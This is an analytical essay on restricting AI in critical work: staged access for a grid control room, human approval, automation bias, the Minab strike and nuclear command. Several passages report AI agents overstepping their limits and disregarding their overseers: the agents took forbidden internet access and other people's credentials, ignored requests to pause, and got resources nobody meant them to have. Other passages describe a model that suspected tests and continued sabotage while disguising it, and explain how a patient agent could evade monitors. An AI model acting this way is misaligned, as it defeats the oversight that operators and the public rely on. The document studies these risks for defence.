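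The other organisations did worse. The first message between agents at OpenAI dates from 12 May, and the alert that exposed them came nearly ten weeks later, on 19 July. The Washington Post, in *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), reported that staff did not notice for weeks. But by OpenAI's own account, one internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet use in late May, and the people who responded to a related outage in July didn't grasp what this meant. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it found them only in its July review. The two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

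An intrusion gives defenders a chance to act, but they may miss it. They are more likely to discover an attack that takes longer. If they had a 20% chance each week of discovering an intruder, for example, an attack that needs four weeks would go unnoticed 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and one that needs twelve weeks only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). A restriction helps by making the attack take longer. A faster attack gives defenders less time to notice it, and the main burst of activity at Hugging Face lasted only two and a half days.

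A ban can also make an AI's intrusion easier to detect. A monitor overseeing an AI that legitimately runs a control room has to judge whether each of its instructions is sensible, but under a ban any instruction from an AI is a sign of intrusion. This advantage weakens if the intruder uses an employee's stolen credentials, and the agents at Hugging Face used other people's credentials.

### Systems in the middle

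A restriction achieves most with systems that could misuse a critical post but would probably fail to seize one. It achieves little when *s₁* and *s₀* are close together. They are close for weak systems, which can do little harm even with a critical post, and for the system that Yudkowsky imagines, which can do enormous harm without one.

The models in the 2026 incidents seem to belong there. They could enter company networks, but one failed to pay for a phone number, and the agents at Hugging Face got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Defenders eventually stopped them.

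It is hard to know how long this middle period will last. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to be about as capable soon. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected, so tests before release may not reveal when a model has moved beyond this period. An operator deciding now should therefore allow for both possibilities. If a 10% and a 38% chance of success without the post are equally likely, the average benefit is 5% × (40% − 24%), or 0.8 percentage points. That is about half the original benefit and eight times the critics' figure.

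Yudkowsky would answer that safety in the middle period is weak evidence of safety later. He accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, but he expects some forms of misalignment to appear only in systems strong enough to seize power. This is a good reason not to treat a restriction as a solution. The middle period still matters, though, because if a system seized power then, people would have no later chance to use what they had learned.

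### The state of vulnerability

The Playbook recommends restrictions but concedes much of the objection. Stix and colleagues expect restrictions to reduce the danger now and in the near future, but think they may stop working later. Competition may weaken them, and very advanced systems may bypass them or persuade people to relax them. Society would then reach the *state of vulnerability*, in which a system has, or could get, enough access to cause loss of control once something goes wrong.

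They compare this state to a bomb that needs only a spark, which could be misalignment or a pure malfunction. Nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction. They think economic and strategic pressure makes it implausible that society will avoid this state, and they expect most paths from there to end in loss of control.

Much of this argument depends on the phrase "could get", which covers two routes to access. If an AI system can break into whatever it needs, society is in the state of vulnerability even if nobody has ever given AI a critical post. For this first route, the Playbook adds little to Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, and its claim is only as strong as the evidence on intrusion, money and persuasion. The second route, in which people hand over access, depends on a forecast of what governments and companies will do. Stix and colleagues give good reasons to expect pressure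 to hand it over, but they also want a permanent refusal to let AI control nuclear weapons directly, which makes sense only if some refusals can last.

Stix and colleagues' argument that a state of vulnerability leads to loss of control depends on the word "eventually". If the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, it reaches 18% after ten years and 64% after fifty. At 0.5% a year, it reaches 5% and 22%. Disaster comes "eventually" in both cases, but the second world is far safer over any period people can plan for. The yearly chance could also fall as defences improve. Stix and colleagues show that nobody could guarantee safety, then use the precautionary principle to conclude that people should assume loss of control will come. That assumption is sensible for preparing, but it isn't evidence that loss of control will happen.

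The amount of access a system could get also matters. A system that could cause a regional blackout and one that could command an army might both meet the definition, but people could recover from the blackout. Restrictions can therefore limit the damage even after society has entered the state.

The 2026 incidents do not show that society has already reached that point. In 2025, Stix and colleagues noted that experts thought AI was not yet capable enough to cause loss of control. OpenAI's agents have since worked out for themselves how to get resources that nobody meant them to have, but the company shut down the tests and quarantined the model most responsible. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology published a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, and unauthorised acquisition of resources is one of its seven indicators. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research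 or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The OpenAI incident began in a test but damaged a real company, so it doesn't fit level 1, although no customer had deployed the model.

Stix and colleagues still consider avoiding the state of vulnerability the most robust option available today. If society reaches it anyway, they recommend several layers of protection to hold off disaster, including tests designed for each job, close monitoring and emergency plans. Operators would have to reassess the risk whenever a system's capabilities, work or access changed. OpenAI has responded similarly to its incident, with stricter isolation, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. These measures cover only OpenAI's systems, so they don't address Yudkowsky's point about less careful developers.

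## What forms can a restriction take, and how does staged access work?

A grid company or defence ministry that wants to use AI has to choose its own restrictions. These take six main forms, each of which depends on something the operator may not have.

### Six forms

A *categorical prohibition* bars AI from a task regardless of test results. It needs a definition that separates the forbidden system from ordinary automation, which is hard to write. For decades, protective relays have automatically cut off faulty power lines. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, focuses on machine learning and AI agents but also counts some rule-based control programs as AI. A law against "AI control of breakers" that used this broader definition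 could outlaw equipment that prevents blackouts.

*Human authorisation* requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. That person needs time, information and the freedom to refuse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists meaningless approvals as an open problem.

*Limits on affordances and permissions* apply the rule of least privilege. They work only if something outside the model enforces them. An instruction not to open breakers doesn't physically stop an agent from doing so, but a data link that only carries measurements out of the control network prevents an agent outside it from sending commands back through that link. Operators also have to consider how permissions combine. An agent that can read outage plans and message field crews might get a line switched off without any access to its breaker. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI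 agents in energy systems, recommends that operators approve what a set of tools can do together, rather than each tool by itself.

*Staged access* grants affordances and permissions step by step. It needs evidence from each step that predicts behaviour at the next, and a way to return to an earlier step. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which sets a ceiling on its autonomy. They then choose a level at or below that ceiling where the risk is acceptable, so a very capable agent may get a junior role. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the company doesn't deploy the agent in that form.

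*Developers' terms of use* forbid certain uses by contract. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can enforce the terms because it can see what customers do and cut them off. It has much less power over a customer who has downloaded the model. A customer with enough bargaining power can also refuse the terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

*Caps on concentration* limit how much of a sector one model may run. Grid engineers already plan for the system to survive the loss of any single major component (the N-1 criterion), and a cap would extend the idea to the loss of any single model. With a cap of 20%, a fault common to every copy of a model would directly disable at most a fifth of the sector. The regulator would need to know which model each vendor's product uses, because ten products may all run on the same one. Even then, different models may share a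 weakness if their developers trained them in similar ways.

### A grid control room, stage by stage

Suppose a regional grid operator wants an AI agent to help with dispatch, which means deciding every fifteen minutes how much each power plant should generate as wind, sunshine and demand change. Licensed dispatchers do this now using optimisation software. Zhang and colleagues argue that renewable power makes the work grow faster than the number of dispatchers can. The operator could introduce the agent in four stages.

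At first the agent receives a copy of the grid's measurements over a one-way link and writes forecasts that nobody acts on. Before connecting it, engineers test it on test equipment, then on a realistic copy of the control system with real hardware attached, the order CISA recommends. Zhang and colleagues would also label the source of everything the agent reads and keep records that let engineers replay its sessions. The labels matter because a language model can mistake text for an instruction, so the agent may obey a command that an intruder plants in a maintenance note. The operator should discover that weakness while the agent can't control anything. The operator disconnects the agent if it tries to access data outside its zone or if its forecasts become worse than the old software's. Disconnecting it is easy at this stage because the dispatchers are still doing the whole job.

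The agent begins to advise once it has matched the old software's forecasts for, say, six months that include at least one major storm. A dispatcher sees its proposed schedule but still decides and enters the orders, noting why they accepted or rejected the advice. The operator moves the agent back to the reading stage if it proposes anything that would break a safety limit, or if its false alarms distract the staff. The old software keeps running as the fallback. Zhang and colleagues think advice alone is a poor fit for dispatch within the day, because a person has to understand every proposal within a fifteen-minute cycle. The operator will therefore be tempted to move the agent to the next stage early.

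At the third stage, the agent turns a schedule into a sequence of switching orders and sends them once a dispatcher approves. The entry test has to look for two failures that Zhang and colleagues predict. First, a sequence may end in a safe state but overload a line partway through, so engineers check every intermediate step. Second, in difficult conditions there may be no schedule that satisfies every limit. An agent that is trying to produce an answer may then loosen a limit, such as the maximum load on a line, and a later check that uses the loosened figure will find nothing wrong. The limits must therefore be in separate software that the agent cannot edit. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) also argues that agents should not set safety boundaries independently. If the agent tries to change a limit even once, it goes back to advising,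 and the dispatchers issue the orders themselves, which they practise regularly.

Finally, the agent acts alone within fixed limits. It might adjust the output of certain plants by up to 50 megawatts per cycle and have to call a dispatcher for anything else. But 24 adjustments of that size in the same direction, over six hours, would add up to 1,200 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The operator therefore also needs to limit the total change. The agent gets no role in the protective relays, which have to react within milliseconds and behave predictably.

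The entry test for this last stage measures the staff as well as the agent. In what Zhang and colleagues call an "unplug-the-agent" drill, the operator withdraws the agent and measures whether the people on duty can take over in the time available. Their skills decay during long uneventful periods, and the agent's performance figures would not reveal this. A failed drill should send the agent back a stage even if it has never made a mistake. CISA also recommends setting thresholds at which control returns to systems without AI. All of these safeguards depend on the old software still working and enough trained dispatchers remaining, so a company that lets its dispatchers go after a good year can no longer withdraw the agent safely.

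Grid operators have little experience of the later stages. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes one prototype, GAIA, that only advises dispatchers, and another, Grid-Agent, that tests its repairs in an isolated environment and can undo them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the few prototypes that carry out a whole cycle of work do so on simulators. CISA's voluntary guidance advises operators to limit active control by AI without human involvement, so it gives little support to the fourth stage. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at or below the supervised level. In May 2026 six cyber agencies from five countries advised organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and not give them broad access to critical systems, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

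### What a clean record proves

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has four similar stages and ties each promotion to demonstrated reliability. However, a failure-free record can demonstrate only a limited degree of reliability statistically.

If an agent has the same probability *p* of failing on every action, and each action is independent of the others, the chance of *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is large, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were any higher than the bound, *n* actions without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

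For a control room in which the agent takes 10,000 actions a year, the bound works out as follows.

| Actions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01, or one a century |

The agent's true failure rate may be much lower than the bound. But an operator who has seen 3,000 actions without a failure cannot rule out 10 failures a year, and would need three years of failure-free operation at full volume to lower that figure to one. If one of the 3,000 actions fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 16 failures a year.

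Few operators would keep the same agent for three years. Zhang and colleagues want them to revalidate an agent whenever its memory or tools change, because after such a change "the thing under test is no longer the thing that was tested". If a new model arrives every six months and the count of live actions restarts, no version gets past 5,000, and the bound never falls below 6 failures a year. Simulators can supply millions of actions quickly, but the result depends on how closely the simulator resembles the grid.

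Ordinary days also make up most of the record. If 1% of actions take place in storms or emergencies, 3,000 clean actions include only 30 such actions, and the upper bound on the failure rate in emergencies is about 10%. A full year has about 100 emergency actions, so all 10 possible failures could fall on the days when the grid is weakest. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that grid operators plan for adverse conditions rather than average ones. This is why Zhang and colleagues want evidence from rare conditions before an agent moves up, and give little weight to accumulated running hours.

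### When the system behaves differently under test

The calculation assumes that the agent fails as often in use as it does in tests. An agent that recognises tests and behaves well during them breaks that assumption. Even three million tests without a failure would not put an upper limit on how often such an agent fails in use.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) report in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. If an operator discarded 29% of 3,000 clean actions as uninformative, 2,130 would remain, and the bound would rise only from 10 to 14 failures a year. But the suspicion was most common in tests of high autonomy and resistance to shutdown, the tests that matter most for takeover. A model that suspects a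 test may also behave as it would otherwise, so the 29% is a reason for doubt and doesn't measure deception.

Test results can also depend on where the test starts. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own. But when testers placed it partway through a sabotage attempt, it continued twice as often as its predecessors did and often tried to disguise what it was doing. An agent in a control room works with months of accumulated memory, which a test with a blank history doesn't reproduce. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that control should rest less on tests before deployment and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

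Their advice helps with faults that appear gradually, but it gives less protection against a patient misaligned agent. Such an agent could behave perfectly as a reader, an adviser and a supervised operator, gaining more permissions to misuse with each promotion. The fixed limits of the last stage are then the main protection, because they hold whatever the agent intends. The operator should set them according to how much damage the agent could do if it used every permission against the grid. Barrett and colleagues note that some researchers think methods based on the probability of failure do not suit complex systems containing AI, even without deception.

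### Deriving restrictions from a model's mistakes

Least privilege requires an operator to remove unnecessary permissions but includes no method for finding them. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, propose working backwards from a model's wrong answers. Their method is a way of applying the advice in the Playbook, which Pistillo co-wrote.

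First, a defence or intelligence agency tests the model on questions that resemble the agency's real work. Staff then list the affordances and permissions the model would need to carry out the wrong answers, and remove any that the right answer doesn't also require.

The paper's example is an AI assistant that handles classified records. An analyst has uploaded handwritten notes from a top secret briefing, and only some lines carry a classification marking. A colleague cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. The right answer is to suggest markings for a person to review and leave the unmarked lines out of the summary. Marking all of those lines top secret without telling anyone would classify too much. Marking them all unclassified, or leaving them unmarked but including them in the summary, could leak top secret material.

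Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions the assistant might hold, then remove two, the permissions to write markings into the notes and to summarise unmarked lines. This makes all three wrong answers impossible, but the assistant can still give the right one because it can suggest markings without applying them.

The paper illustrates the method on this one invented question and contains no results from an actual model. The three wrong answers are part of the question, not errors a system made. The demonstration also assumes that the agency can enforce the restrictions. The assistant is still allowed to read top secret documents and send summaries to the analyst, so it could leak something if the rule on what goes into a summary failed. The right answer needs both permissions, and the method can't remove anything that right and wrong answers share.

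The same approach could work in the control room. Engineers might ask the agent what it would do when no schedule satisfies every limit. If it answers that it would raise a line's maximum load, they can withdraw its permission to edit limits, since no correct answer requires it. But a model that hides its intentions will give the right answer, and any mistakes it makes won't reveal those intentions. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, along with unrealistic questions and gaps in coverage, and present the method as a supplement to other safety work.

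### Should any ban be permanent?

Under staged access, enough evidence should eventually open the next stage. A categorical prohibition closes certain posts to AI regardless of the evidence. One argument for it is that the evidence can't exist, because nobody can observe 3,000 nuclear launch decisions, and a first failure might leave no chance to learn from it. Another is that if a ban ends when a system passes a test, everyone who wants the system has a reason to make the test easy. A third concerns self-government. People may want to keep certain decisions even if a machine would make them better, as they may prefer a clumsy democracy to an efficient dictator.

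The argument against permanent bans is that they may lead to avoidable deaths. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that some people in the industry think it becomes irrational or even unethical to keep AI from control once it can prevent disasters better than any person. They argue that self-driving cars, for example, should replace human drivers once statistics show that the cars are safer. By the same reasoning, if human dispatchers made 20 serious errors a year and an AI agent's record showed that it would make at most 10, permanently banning AI from the power grid's control room would mean accepting avoidable blackouts.

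Cars are the easiest case for this argument. A fleet makes a huge number of trips, and one crash rarely causes the next, so crash statistics are a reliable guide to safety. An AI system commanding an army would have no comparable record before the war in which that record mattered. Error rates are also little help in detecting a system that behaves well until it can seize power. They can justify lifting a restriction meant to prevent accidents, but they are much weaker grounds for lifting one meant to prevent takeover. A permanent ban is therefore most reasonable for the few posts where one betrayal could not be undone.

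The question became a public dispute in November 2026. In October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had told a Harvard audience that the AI industry largely accepts a future in which machines take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported that he called this a "silent consensus" and said people hold it because they think the outcome is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good. He published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), presenting it as his personal view.

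A week later, Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

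Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its report. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his reply centred on the difference between letting AI govern and letting it complete tasks. He called handing governance to AI a terrible idea, but had "mixed" views on letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products.

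The executives publicly agree about governance, but the distinction between governing and doing a task is less helpful for weapons, utilities and money. Dispatching electricity looks like a task, yet whoever controls a country's supply has power over its government. Amodei's principle would support permanently barring AI from the job if it gives that kind of power, while his openness to automation would support staged access if the job is only difficult. He has also suggested a condition unrelated to power or difficulty, telling CBS in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Under that condition, a restriction could end because a rival had deployed such weapons, even if no test had shown the system to be safe.

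## Does requiring human approval keep the decision in human hands?

Few existing rules ban AI from critical work outright. Most allow it as long as a person approves its actions or can step in, and the United States and others have policies requiring human oversight of the use of force. The person overseeing the AI needs time, information and the freedom to refuse, and working with AI can reduce all three.

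### Three degrees of human control

Suppose an army uses an AI system to choose targets for a gun battery. People could control it in one of three ways.

- *Approval of each action*, or human authorisation. The battery doesn't fire until an officer agrees.
- *Supervision.* The system orders fire by itself while an officer watches, ready to stop it.
- *Limits set in advance.* A commander fixes the area, the hours and the kinds of target, and the system acts alone within them.

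The arrangements differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. If the officer is busy with something else, the battery doesn't fire under an approval rule but does under supervision. A supervisor also has to spot an error in time. If the battery fires 20 seconds after the system picks a target, and checking the drone video takes 30, the supervisor can't finish the check in time to stop it. Under limits set in advance, the commander decides before any particular target appears, so can't take account of a bus that drives into the area an hour later.

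Approving every action doesn't always give people the most control. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each, and may know less about them than a commander who has spent a day choosing an area with no civilians in it.

### When approval becomes a formality

An officer whose consent is required before a weapons battery can fire has formal authority, but they have real influence only if they would reject a bad recommendation from the AI. The approval rate doesn't show whether they would, because a careful officer with an excellent system and a careless officer with a poor one might both approve 99% of proposals.

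*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, and reject advice they should have trusted. The paper's example of this is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

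More reliable systems can make automation bias worse. A research review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so that errors get through in 1% of cases. Its successor is wrong only 2% of the time, but its reviewers trust it more and catch only 40% of the errors. Errors now get through in 1.2% of cases, slightly more than before. A misaligned system that waited before acting would also benefit, because its reviewers would trust it most when it turned against them.

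Speed and volume also weaken human review. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps using it needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that took more than 2,000 to run during the Iraq war. That leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake or object to an order.

The hardest problem is that the person approving a decision may depend on the AI system for facts. An officer may have plenty of time and no particular trust in AI, but still see the battlefield only through the system's maps and summaries. If a database wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks, the recommendation to strike it and the map that seems to confirm the recommendation will contain the same error, so the officer can't find it by comparing them.

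### Experiments with wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds for each picture. After they answered, a supposed team member recommended an answer, and they could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been thoroughly tested, and whether its answer was right.

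How often people switched their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a modest background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little familiarity therefore seems to produce more reliance than either ignorance or expertise. People who were better at the task also switched less often, about 18% of the time for those who got every practice picture right and over 25% for those who got none right. Switching wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes correct.

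In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. Using only the trials with wrong advice and adjusting for factors such as practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

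The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups kept their original answer after correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although Kahn and colleagues can't tell how much of this came from distrust of the AI and how much from confidence in the first answer.

The comparison is encouraging but doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI, and scored 77% in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and the civilians took the test three years earlier. Cadets are also students, not officers with years of experience using a particular system. The test covered only errors of commission, whereas errors of omission are the main danger for a supervisor who is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. Ten rounds are also too few to build the trust that develops over months of good advice.

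### Can an AI adviser talk people round?

An adviser can also change a person's mind by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Compared with a chat about something else, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised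 it by 21.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive they were. Accuracy mattered much less, and people were barely more likely to feel their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. This may be the study's most worrying result for someone who has to approve an AI system's proposals.

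Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a slower and more hidden kind of influence. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

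The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest, since a focused conversation with an AI persuaded people in both. Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared outside them.

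Unlike a voter, an officer with an AI adviser asks it about the decision at hand. The adviser doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up, and the officer may have no prior view for it to overcome. That makes the focused conversation a better model than the covert one. But officers have colleagues, professional training and a reason to get the answer right, none of which the experiments reproduced. So it would be wrong to assume that an AI could move them by 21 points, or by any other figure from these studies.

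Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. This is reassuring for elections held long after a conversation, but not for irreversible orders, because an AI would need to persuade someone for only a few minutes.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used AI advice with human approval on a large scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to US officials, the Maven system helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons. Information that had taken hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes. The Decoder reports that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.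 One team working round the clock would have had 86 seconds to review each target, and 20 teams sharing the work would have had about 29 minutes. The number of people who reviewed the targets and the time they spent are not public.

On the same day, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts run as high as 175. Most of the victims were children. US military investigators had found by March that the United States was responsible, according to a New York Times report described in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). By September the military had not officially accepted responsibility.

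The best-supported explanation is that the targeting data was out of date. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and those buildings were lawful targets, according to the legal website Just Security. US Central Command reportedly took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school as military. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, attributes the lack of a proper check to the speed of the war's opening phase. The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note because the systems didn't share data.

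Accounts conflict on AI's part in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site and cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed overreliance on AI, old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Military Times reports that former military officials, in comments to Semafor, blamed the people who had fed Maven stale data. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

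The US military used AI widely to choose targets in this campaign, but it has not been established that AI caused this strike. The conflicting accounts could both be partly right. People may have entered the wrong label, and Maven may then have passed it on as a recommendation that looked freshly checked.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If he is right, the strike is evidence against relying on approval alone, since approval did not save the school. Nothing suggests that the software was pursuing a goal of its own. But a misaligned system trying to get a particular building destroyed would also need a hurried reviewer and a wrong database entry that nobody checked.

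### Making approval count

Defenders of human approval can reply that these faults come from bad procedures and that better procedures would fix them. The evidence varies considerably by remedy.

The West Point results give some support for training, with the reservations above. A warning may also help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that an AI meant to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. But *Just the Facts* (2026) found no detectable weakening when an AI argued against conspiracy theories, and participants lowered their belief by about 9 points even though the researchers had told them what the AI would do. Perhaps people resist more readily on policy questions, where they expect spin, than when offered evidence. A targeting recommendation consists mostly of claimed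 evidence, so a warning might help an officer reviewing one less than it helps people judging policy arguments.

There is stronger evidence that independent information helps people judge an AI's advice. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026), people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Some people learned the correct answer after each conversation. By the end, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. People who got no such feedback did not learn to favor the accurate AI, following it 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

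This favours some jobs over others. A grid dispatcher who follows bad advice may see a line overload within minutes, provided the meters don't depend on the same AI. An officer who approves strikes may learn months later, or never, that the system misidentified a target. The separate check on the Minab target also had a weakness. When targeting data is old, intelligence officers are expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images, but that agency also uses Maven.

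Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). An AI could catch an outdated label by comparing the target with recent images, but it would repeat the error if it relied on the databases that contain it.

Slower procedures also have experimental support. Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to the pace of a human debater. Instead of sending nearly 300 words almost instantly, it sent messages of about 50 words that took around 90 seconds to arrive. Its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The slower AI was still as persuasive as an elite debater with about 16 hours of preparation, so a delay would reduce its influence without removing it. But armies and companies buy these systems to avoid delay, and the cost of human review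 gives them another reason to shorten the delay.

The evidence on the right to refuse is the least direct. In the aircraft experiments, people often kept their own answer against the advice, but they faced no penalty for doing so. An officer who rejects a target may have to explain the decision to a commander who trusts the system. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could do harm by requiring more trust in AI than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual is biased. Refusal is also difficult once an organization has no other way to do the job, as when a grid company has let its dispatchers go.

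An army or utility could measure whether its reviewers use their right to reject the AI's recommendations by planting some it knows are wrong, with safeguards to stop them from taking effect. If reviewers caught 38 out of 40, the approval rule would be an effective check, but if they caught only 10, the AI would in effect be making the decisions. Some of the planted errors would have to look right on the system's own screens, because reviewers can't catch those without another source of facts.

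## What keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in some form, that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Most of these promises are political statements that a later government could drop. They also cover the decision to launch much more fully than the warnings and advice a leader would base it on.

### From warning to release

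*Nuclear command and control* is the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, order a nuclear strike and release the weapons. In the United States, satellites and radars watch for missile launches, and officers judge whether a signal comes from a real missile and whether that missile is a threat. Advisers then brief the president on possible responses and targets. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. The order goes to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos, who check that it is genuine before they launch.

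Automation is most established at the start of this chain. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated, because machines detect and track possible launches while people interpret the results. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

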